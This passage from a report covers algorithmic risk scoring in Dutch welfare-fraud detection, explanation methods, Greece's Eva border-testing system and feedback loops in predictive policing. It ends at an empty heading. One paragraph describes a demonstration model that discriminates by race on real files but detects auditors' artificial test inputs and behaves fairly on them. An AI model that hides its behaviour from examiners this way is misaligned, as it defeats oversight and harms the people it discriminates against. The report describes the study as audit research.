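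Some traits had larger effects. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch-language skill together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch.

Changing one input can require changing others. Someone with two children, for example, must also be recorded as a parent, and the journalists had to account for more than 130 such dependencies. Even so, the method can create profiles that rarely occur in reality, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and the model's output for them may mean little. As a check, the journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, and mostly got similar results.

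They also invented complete profiles. The Pulitzer Center reprint starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th on a list of 30,000 that runs from lowest to highest risk. Anyone above 27,000 is at risk of an investigation. Changing him to a woman raises the rank by 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The profile is now "Sara", a struggling single mother ranked at about 28,700. A migrant called "Yusef" gets nearly the same rank. He speaks Arabic, shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and has a caseworker who doubts that he will find work.

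These ranks are approximate because the journalists did not have the real list and simulated one from the average and spread of scores, which the city gave them. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. When the journalists gave everyone in the training data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored as high-risk, over five times the share when everyone was given the traits of a single Dutch man.

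All these figures describe the version in use in 2020 and 2021. After the audit office's report in 2021, a member of parliament asked whether Rotterdam was using self-learning algorithms. According to the city's statement in the reply, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the model estimated risk and did not detect fraud. In this report's terms, it was a locked model, which the city replaced with a newly trained one every year. About 70% of the inputs stayed the same between the first version and the last. The journalists' results may therefore not hold for someone the city investigated in 2018.

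### Whether it beat random selection

The city's pilot compared high-scoring recipients with a control group picked at random. About 40% of the investigations into high scorers led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money, compared with 30% in the control group. The city ended the benefits of 22% of the 151 high scorers it investigated, and 9% of the controls. The team estimated that using the model for about 3,000 investigations a year would save €2 million annually.

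The later model was 50% better than random selection, according to internal documents. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". The curve plots the share of rule-breakers the model would catch against the share of innocent people it would flag, at every possible cut-off. Rotterdam's curve ran only slightly above the line for random selection.

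Mitchell and the city were looking at different parts of the ranking. A model can rank 30,000 people poorly and still place somewhat more rule-breakers near the top, which is all the city needed to save money. In the pilot, investigations of around six in ten high scorers found nothing to reclaim and no reason to end their benefit.

The journalists also could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. Women's higher scores might have reflected more violations, more frequent investigation in the past, or neither. Finding out would have required the outcome of each investigation, preferably for people picked at random. The city would not release those outcomes, so the obstacle was secrecy rather than the complexity of the model's decision trees.

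### Warnings before the journalists arrived

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already reported in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021 that nobody had properly organised responsibility for the fraud model. Nobody could trace the ethical choices behind it, and welfare recipients could not see what part it had played in their being invited to an investigation. The auditors warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for another trait and so bias the results. The city accepted all six recommendations.

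The city had also looked for bias itself. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores. Officials never ran that test, but they ran similar ones and found that some groups were over-represented. They changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. That year, the city councillor Richard Moti insisted that there was no bias in the input or the output.

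The city accepted the journalists' findings. It said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions, that no such model could be entirely free of bias, and that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had therefore found the problem before the journalists, who were the first outsiders able to measure it and who published the numbers.

### Explaining one score afterwards

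The number of places Sara climbed up the list with each added trait depends on the order of the changes, so it doesn't fully explain her score. If the journalists had added the money problems before the children, both figures might have been different, because the trees combine traits.

SHAP, introduced in 2017, is a feature-attribution method, which divides a model's score among its inputs. It averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added, using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Suppose an invented model gives 10 points to someone who speaks good Dutch and lives alone. Poor Dutch by itself raises the score to 20, sharing a flat by itself raises it to 15, and the two together raise it to 45.

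| Order of adding the traits | Points for poor Dutch | Points for sharing a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Sharing a flat first | 45 − 15 = 30 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 |

The values add up to the full increase of 35 points, but the traits on their own account for only 10 and 5. The other 20 arise only when both traits are present, which the explanation doesn't show.

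A recipient whose score would drop from 45 to 15 if she learned Dutch might expect it to drop only to 25 after reading that poor Dutch added 20 points to her score. An auditor could be misled too. A second model always adds 20 points for poor Dutch and 15 for sharing a flat. SHAP gives the same explanation for this recipient under both models, but somebody with poor Dutch who lives alone scores 20 in the first and 30 in the second. With a cut-off of 25, only the second model would send that person to the investigators.

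LIME, which dates from 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of one person's file, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. The formula is easy to read, but it describes the model's behaviour only near that file, and it can change with the definition of "near".

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a paper on the geopolitics of AI, cites studies in which different methods gave contradictory attributions for the same output. Some of these contradictions arise because the methods measure different things. In the example, poor Dutch adds 10 points for someone who lives alone, 30 for someone who shares a flat and 20 on average. All three figures are correct, but an official who has to give a reason can choose whichever one suits, and the recipient has no way of knowing that there were others.

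Tran also warns that these explanations can hide bias. Dylan Slack and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020. LIME and the common version of SHAP work by feeding artificial files into a model, so the researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real files but detected most of the artificial ones and ignored race when scoring them. The explanations often pointed to an irrelevant input instead of race. The trick works best against an auditor who can only submit test cases. Someone who has the model and its code, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, can look for a component that separates real files from artificial ones.

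Supporters of attribution can answer some of these objections well. SHAP's developers later published a version for tree models that calculates Shapley values exactly from the trees, without sampling, and can report the effects of pairs separately. In the example, it would separate the 10 and 5 points from the 20 that the traits produce together, which is a complete account. More recent software extends this to larger groups of inputs. But the results can be very long, because Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and a tree with nine questions can combine more than two inputs at once. Someone also has to decide what a file "without" poor Dutch should contain, and that choice affects the numbers.

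Attribution also helps find faults. Tran mentions an image model that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. The example comes from the paper that introduced LIME, for which the researchers trained a bad model on purpose, and LIME's explanations showed that it relied on the snow. A rough clue is enough for this purpose because a data scientist can then test a suspicious input by changing it, as the journalists did.

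A citizen deciding whether to object needs more than a clue about how the model reached its output. In 2026 Tran still describes the available techniques as mostly after-the-fact accounts that don't reconstruct that process, and expects accountability to depend more on audits, certification and documented procedures. Tran compares this with how regulators approve medicines based on trials, without fully understanding how the medicines work. Rotterdam's pilot was a small trial of that kind, but it measured the city's gains and did not compare errors between groups.

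### What the city could write in a letter

In 2023 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, asked an independent committee of academics, ombudsman staff and a city official from Tilburg to consider the Rotterdam case. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that cities may use algorithms to select people for re-examination under strict conditions, but that Rotterdam's method was too complex to explain meaningfully to the people it selected. They called the method XGBoost, and the city's 2018 report names a different kind of gradient boosting, but the objection applies equally to both.

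The committee drafted two sample explanations of why a recipient was selected. With boosted trees, the city could only tell her how many trees had selected her because of her age and how many because of her living situation. That explanation would not be accurate for Rotterdam's model, because no single tree selects anyone and each only adds a small value to a total. With a simple profile, the city could name the age range and type of household that led to her selection, which she could check against her own life and dispute.

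El Aazani and colleagues recommended combining simpler methods, such as logistic regression, with random checks. They would allow age and missed appointments as criteria, but not gender, postcode, low literacy or the number of children. Low literacy may indicate that someone is likely to make mistakes on a form, so they thought a city could reasonably use it to offer help, but not to pick people for a stressful inspection.

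Rotterdam was already planning a successor along similar lines. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) says that the new model would use glass-box techniques, so that officials could explain an individual score, and would learn only from people the city had picked at random. Developers would drop any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected trait. The city was stricter than the committee in counting age as a protected trait.

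Several inputs that each fall below 0.3 can still reveal a person's background when a model combines them. The plan therefore included a second check, which compared the makeup of the finished list with that of the welfare population and required them to match. If 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those selected should be too.

The plan was weaker on accuracy. It required the model to beat random selection by at least 1%, and said the model would do so by definition because its training data came from random checks. Random data removes one source of bias, but it does not guarantee that a model will predict better than chance. Only new investigations could show whether this one did, and in the meantime Rotterdam was choosing people by random sample. Amsterdam also wanted a fraud model that it could explain and defend, and spent years trying to build one.

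## Amsterdam's attempt at an explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam's picked people already on welfare. An Amsterdam caseworker normally reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and, in some cases, visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases.

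Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as protecting applicants from debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw.

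Amsterdam tried to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch systems. It chose a glass-box model with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Rotterdam's model had used 315. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

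Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its training data could be biased in the same way as Rotterdam's. It learned to predict the label "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff applied subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### How the model adds up a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a paper from Microsoft, define it as a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

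score = baseline + f₁(assets) + f₂(addresses) + f₃(earlier benefits) + …

Anyone can plot each function as a curve, with the input on the horizontal axis and the points it adds or subtracts on the vertical axis. The formula from the rent example then turns the total points into a probability.

Training resembles Rotterdam's gradient boosting, in which each small tree reduces the errors left by the earlier ones, but here each tree can use only one input. The program builds a tiny tree for assets, then one for addresses, and so on. It repeats this round thousands of times in very small steps so that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Adding up all the trees for assets gives the assets curve. This would not work for Rotterdam's trees because each could combine several inputs.

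An official scores an applicant by looking up one value on each curve and adding up the values. The example below uses three of Smart Check's inputs, with invented points.

| Input | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same for everyone | −0.2 |
| Assets | €5,400 | +0.5 |
| Addresses on file | Two | +0.1 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | −0.1 |
| Total | | 0.3 |

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.57

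Smart Check's real cut-off was 0.56, so this applicant would go to the investigators. The official can tell her that her assets counted most against her. If she shows that the second address is an outdated record, and the curve gives −0.2 for a single address, her total drops to 0 and her probability to 0.50, which is below the cut-off. Assets of €5,400 add 0.5 points for every applicant, whatever else is in the file, so an official doesn't need SHAP or another post-hoc method to work out why someone was flagged.

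Nori and colleagues' software can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as assets and addresses, and a person can read each term as a two-way table. Fifteen inputs form 105 pairs, so a model that used many of these pairs would take much longer to read.

### Which errors the city counted

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model, given below per 1,000 people in each group.

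| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 346 | 530 |
| People wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. Both were possible because the share of applications that merited investigation differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports explains that when these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The rates also depended on the investigators' judgement, which could itself be biased.

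The city chose the second measure because it saw unfounded investigations as the harm and wanted each group to bear an equal share of them. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before they introduce a model, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

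### Reweighting the past

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, the records cover 100 Western applicants, 50 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A program trained on these records will treat anything common among non-Western applicants, such as having several addresses, as a warning sign. One standard correction gives each investigation-worthy case a weight of 55/60, or 0.92, if the applicant is non-Western and 55/50, or 1.1, if the applicant is Western. The remaining cases are weighted in the opposite direction, at 45/40 for non-Western applicants and 45/50 for Western ones. Each group now counts as having 55 investigation-worthy cases out of 100, so nationality by itself no longer predicts the label.

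Amsterdam set its weights this way, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Other gaps became much larger, including the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the disadvantage of full-time parents. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which Lighthouse Reports found later. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. Such bias is harder to detect because each further split leaves fewer people in each group.

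### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, when the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third official made the decision.

| | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
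|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Roughly equal | Dutch |
| Gender wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Smart Check also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, and the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation barely changed.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than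 a fifth of the time.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing because the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

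The work went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the model also meant choosing to return to that process. Amsterdam promised a report on caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at assessing applications.

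### How much the readable model helped

Amsterdam found its model's faults and acted on them within months of the model going live, while Rotterdam used successive models for about four years. Amsterdam's model was readable, which made some of the scrutiny easier. The city could publish a short list of inputs, critics could object to particular ones, and journalists could invent an applicant and see how each fact affected the score.

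Reading the model's curves would not have revealed its bias against non-Dutch applicants, because nationality was not an input. An auditor could see that having several addresses raised an applicant's score, but not how many migrants had several addresses or how often investigators cleared them. The city found the bias by comparing the model's flags with investigators' findings for each group. This outcome testing would also have worked on a black-box model, and it failed in Rotterdam only because that city withheld the outcomes.

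European data protection law also prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests for city staff to run on the real files and received only totals, so they had to trust the city's numbers. When the city reran its analysis, it could not reproduce its own division of the records into training and test sets, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. The conclusions were substantively the same, but the city should be able to repeat its tests as well as explain every score.

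### The recipients' objections

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 it told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The council wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

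The council objected to subjecting every applicant to an algorithm because of a few, and a better explanation of each score would not have answered that objection. The city could reply that caseworkers already screened everyone, and that Smart Check looked for costly mistakes as well as fraud. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs and the requirement that people document every change that might affect their benefits.

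The city's account in openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence* omits the council's demand to stop. It credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, and says the city eventually discontinued the algorithm.

De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, also doubts that technical corrections are enough, because discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. She suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of effort.

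### Whether a black-box model would have done better

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as benefit files. Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. On this view, Amsterdam's insistence on a readable model may not explain Smart Check's poor results.

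In Rudin's work on power failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Readable results helped more, because the team could spot and correct mistakes in the data. Short models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error. Rudin's equally accurate alternative uses only age and the number of past crimes.

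Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they cannot match the model everywhere. If one did, an agency could use it instead of the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal to ban black-box models from decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

Recent benchmarks mostly support the claim about accuracy. They measure AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

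- *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 data sets. Explainable boosting machines averaged 0.9188, just ahead of the black-box methods LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Sixteen of the data sets were artificial, though, and the averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the real ones.
- In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on health-survey data. The best alternative, a large model pre-trained on tables, scored 0.8440 but took 1,154 seconds to process what the readable model did in 0.1.
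- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a real cost. Its black-box model scored 0.917 and a readable sum of smooth curves scored 0.900, so the black-box model would rank 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000.

The last result concerns an older kind of additive model, but it also challenges Rudin's second argument. Simple curves derived from the black-box model's explanations predicted almost as well as the model itself, so an agency could keep the accuracy and lose little insight. That is reassuring about the general pattern of a model's decisions, but it does not guarantee that the reason given in one applicant's letter is correct.

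Readable methods also vary widely in quality. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 of them on 216 real data sets and found that explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. In the 40-data-set comparison, the more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. An agency may therefore lose some accuracy if it insists on a rule short enough to print in a letter, but it probably loses very little if it accepts 15 curves. A black-box model would still have learned from the same 3,400 Amsterdam cases, with the same subjective labels.

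### Whether simple models are worse for minorities

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, raise a different objection to simple models. Suppose a college simplifies its ranking by ignoring admissions essays. A disadvantaged applicant with a brilliant essay now gets the same score as everyone else with her grades. Considering essays again would move her up, making the intake both stronger and more equal. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement is always possible when one group is disadvantaged and a rule gives people who really differ the same average score.

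Simplifying can also create a reason to discriminate. If disadvantaged applicants write weaker essays on average because their schools had less money, a college that no longer sees the essays can predict better by marking down all disadvantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to American laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. A field experiment found that racial gaps in callbacks grew where such laws took effect, possibly because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

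The proof applies only partly to Smart Check. Amsterdam dropped age as an input, which lumps different people together as the proof describes, but adding up separate curves is a different kind of simplification. The proof also assumes a true measure of each person's merit that does not depend on their group. Amsterdam had only its investigators' opinions, so a more complex model might have reproduced their prejudices more precisely.

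Rystrøm and colleagues consider this tension unavoidable, but Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *SoK*, a survey of the research. They report that the conflict exists in theory, but that in practice the trade-off depends on the data and on how researchers define simplicity. Black-box models also have their own fairness problem. Several of the surveyed studies found that post-hoc explanations were less accurate for some groups than for others, often to the disadvantage of minorities.

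## Systems that learn while in use: Greek border tests and predictive policing

Rotterdam's fraud model changed once a year, when the city trained a new one. In the summer of 2020, Greece's border-testing system, Eva, revised its criteria every day. Crime-prediction software that American police forces bought in the 2010s also produced new predictions daily from the latest incidents. Eva and the police software both learned from results that their earlier outputs had helped to produce. Eva's design corrected for this, but the design of the best-known police product did not.

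### How Eva chose whom to test

In 2020, Greece wanted tourists to return but could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. The government first planned to pick households at random, then worked with university researchers on Eva, a program that chose which ones to test. Eva used reinforcement learning, which means it improved its choices by learning from the results of earlier ones. It ran at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2021 by Eva's designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, reports the results.

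Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, stating its country and region of origin and one member's age group and gender. Eva then followed a loop:

1. It sorted travellers into types. At first, each country was one type. Once a week, a regression looked for groups whose results were clearly worse than their country's average. If Madrid stood out, "Spain" became "Madrid" and "the rest of Spain". Age and gender never made enough difference to create a new type.
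2. It estimated each type's infection rate every day from about two weeks of test results.
3. It gave most of the day's tests to the types with the highest estimated rates, and some to types whose rates were still uncertain.
4. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and the program used them in its next estimates.

The tests for uncertain types helped Eva detect new outbreaks, though some Greek officials initially thought they were a waste. If Eva had tested only the riskiest types, after a few days it would have had no recent results for the others and would have missed an outbreak among them. The designers adjusted the system so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

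The delay in getting results also meant that an uncertain type would have stayed uncertain for up to two days, and the program would have kept sending it tests, possibly thousands. Eva therefore counted each pending test as if it had already come back with an average result. For a type with an estimated rate of 1%, that meant adding 0.01 of a positive and 0.99 of a negative. The estimate stayed the same but the uncertainty shrank, so the next tests went to other types.

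### A change of criteria that the log explains

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a simple percentage was unreliable for countries with few arrivals. One positive in 20 tests would suggest a rate of 5%, but that positive would probably be due to chance. Eva combined each traveller type's results with the average for countries under similar travel rules. The average mostly determined the estimate when a type had few results, and mattered less as results accumulated.

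In an invented example, every type starts as if it already had 1 positive in 100 tests:

estimate = (1 + positives) / (100 + tests)

| Type | Actual results | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 positives in 200 tests | 4 / 300 | 1.33% |
| B | 1 positive in 20 tests | 2 / 120 | 1.67% |
| B, after 40 more negatives | 1 positive in 60 tests | 2 / 160 | 1.25% |

Type B ranks first until the 40 negatives arrive, and then type A does. The criteria changed without anyone rewriting a rule, so a type B traveller who would have been tested on Monday may be let through without a test on Thursday. The log records the reason, and an auditor who has the test results can redo the division for either day and get the same ranking.

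An auditor would also need the real log to record the date of every result and the settings in force that day. Eva discarded results after about two weeks, so a type's estimate could change simply because an old positive had expired. The starting average changed with other countries' results, and the designers periodically adjusted the weight given to uncertainty.

Such a log makes it possible to check whether even a self-learning system is still the one that people approved. Eva's ranking might last only a day, so approving it would be of little use. Officials could instead approve the procedure that produced it, and an auditor could check that the procedure had stayed the same and that each day's ranking followed from it.

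This depended on a readable procedure. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues tried gradient boosting, the black-box method Rotterdam used, on 67,154 of Eva's records. They then added one invented positive case from country A and retrained the model. The estimate for country B, which had been above 3%, fell by 81%, while country G's rose by 504%. A log would have recorded the extra case, but officials could not have learned from it why a positive case from country A made country B look safer. Officials were using estimates like these for travel rules, so the designers considered such swings dangerous.

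### What Eva achieved

In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on published cases, deaths or the share of positive tests in each traveller's home country. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), a page with the journal's press release, gives the same figures. The advantage over random testing fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them.

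Greece never ran the random alternative alongside Eva, so the designers had to estimate its results. Suppose Eva tested half of the arrivals of one type and found 10 infections. There were probably about 20 in total, so testing 17% at random would have found three or four. The calculation works only if Eva tested some people of every type, which means that the tests reserved for learning also made it possible to evaluate the system. (The evaluators were the people who built Eva, though, and privacy law keeps the detailed records from outsiders. The code and a coarser set of data are public.)

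Greek officials also used the estimates in border policy. If a country's rate looked high, usually above 0.5%, they discussed putting it on a "grey list", whose travellers needed a negative laboratory test before arrival. They grey-listed ten countries over the summer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva caught at the border in the peak season. Published case counts would have been a poor substitute because they typically lagged nine days behind the infection rate among travellers. Models that used only public statistics were barely better than chance at telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones.

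Few health systems have followed Greece's example. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, finds that most studies go no further than simulations and treats Eva as an impressive exception. It finds no lockdown or travel restriction that relied on reinforcement learning alone.

### Crime records and where police look

PredPol, the best-known crime-prediction product, borrowed its mathematics from earthquakes. A crime raises the expected number of crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time:

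expected crimes today = local baseline + the sum, over past crimes, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, values invented for illustration, a burglary yesterday adds 0.027 to today's figure and one ten days ago adds 0.011. Police patrol the places with the highest totals, and the crimes they record there go into the next calculation.

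An expert can read this formula, and it contains nothing about race or income. The problem is in the records it uses. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better than policing, which is that "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers notice a drug deal only on the street where they are standing, so the records can miss deals elsewhere.

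In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software has sent the patrols.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a recorded crime in neighbourhood A and a black ball for one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of black balls is both the system's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

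Suppose first that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The urn should settle at an even split, but it settles at a random share that depends on the starting balls and chance in the early draws. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so the officer may well end up spending 90% of the time in one neighbourhood even though both have the same crime rate.

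Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. B then has 52.4% of the crime (11 / 21) and should get that share of the patrols. The table shows how the urn allocates them instead.

| Share of patrols going to B | Expected new balls per day for A | Expected new balls per day for B | B's share of new balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 | 52.4% |
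| 60% | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 | 62.3% |
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 90.8% |

B's share of the new balls is always higher than its current share of patrols, so its share of the urn keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime rates.

They also ran the urn on two Oakland neighbourhoods, using historical police records as the starting balls and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The first neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. The result matched an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in which PredPol's own algorithm kept sending police back to the same parts of Oakland.

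Reported incidents weaken the effect considerably, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, it gives B 73% instead of the correct 67%. The urn model therefore ends up sending all patrols to one area only when the system relies on incidents that officers discover themselves. This would largely be the case for drug offences, but not for burglaries, which victims usually report. However, in simulations of PredPol itself, the predictions stayed unreliable even with many reported incidents in the data.

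### The proposed correction

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. Each area then contributes the same share of its crime rate to the records (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B), so areas with equal crime rates look the same. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then settled around the correct rates, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

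A police force could apply this correction without seeing inside the software, because it changes only the data going in. The force would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and how likely the system had been to send them there. It would also lose information, since the system discards 82% of the discovered incidents in the 90/10 example.

Eva avoided the problem more simply, by counting negative results as well as positive ones. It divided positives by total tests, so testing more travelers from a country did not by itself make that country look more infected. PredPol counted incidents without adjusting for how long officers had spent looking for them. In the urn model, too, a visit that finds no crime does not change the urn's contents.

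The correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues admit that it might fail otherwise. In a simulation based on Bogotá, a system that used only victims' reports, which patrols could not distort, still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) include the study in their review of the research in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, and they also simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They confirmed the feedback loop but found a similar one in hot spots policing, the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. A force that drops the software may therefore still have a feedback loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but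 its bias grew faster and might later have exceeded that of hot spots policing. In some runs, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods.

### What became of the products

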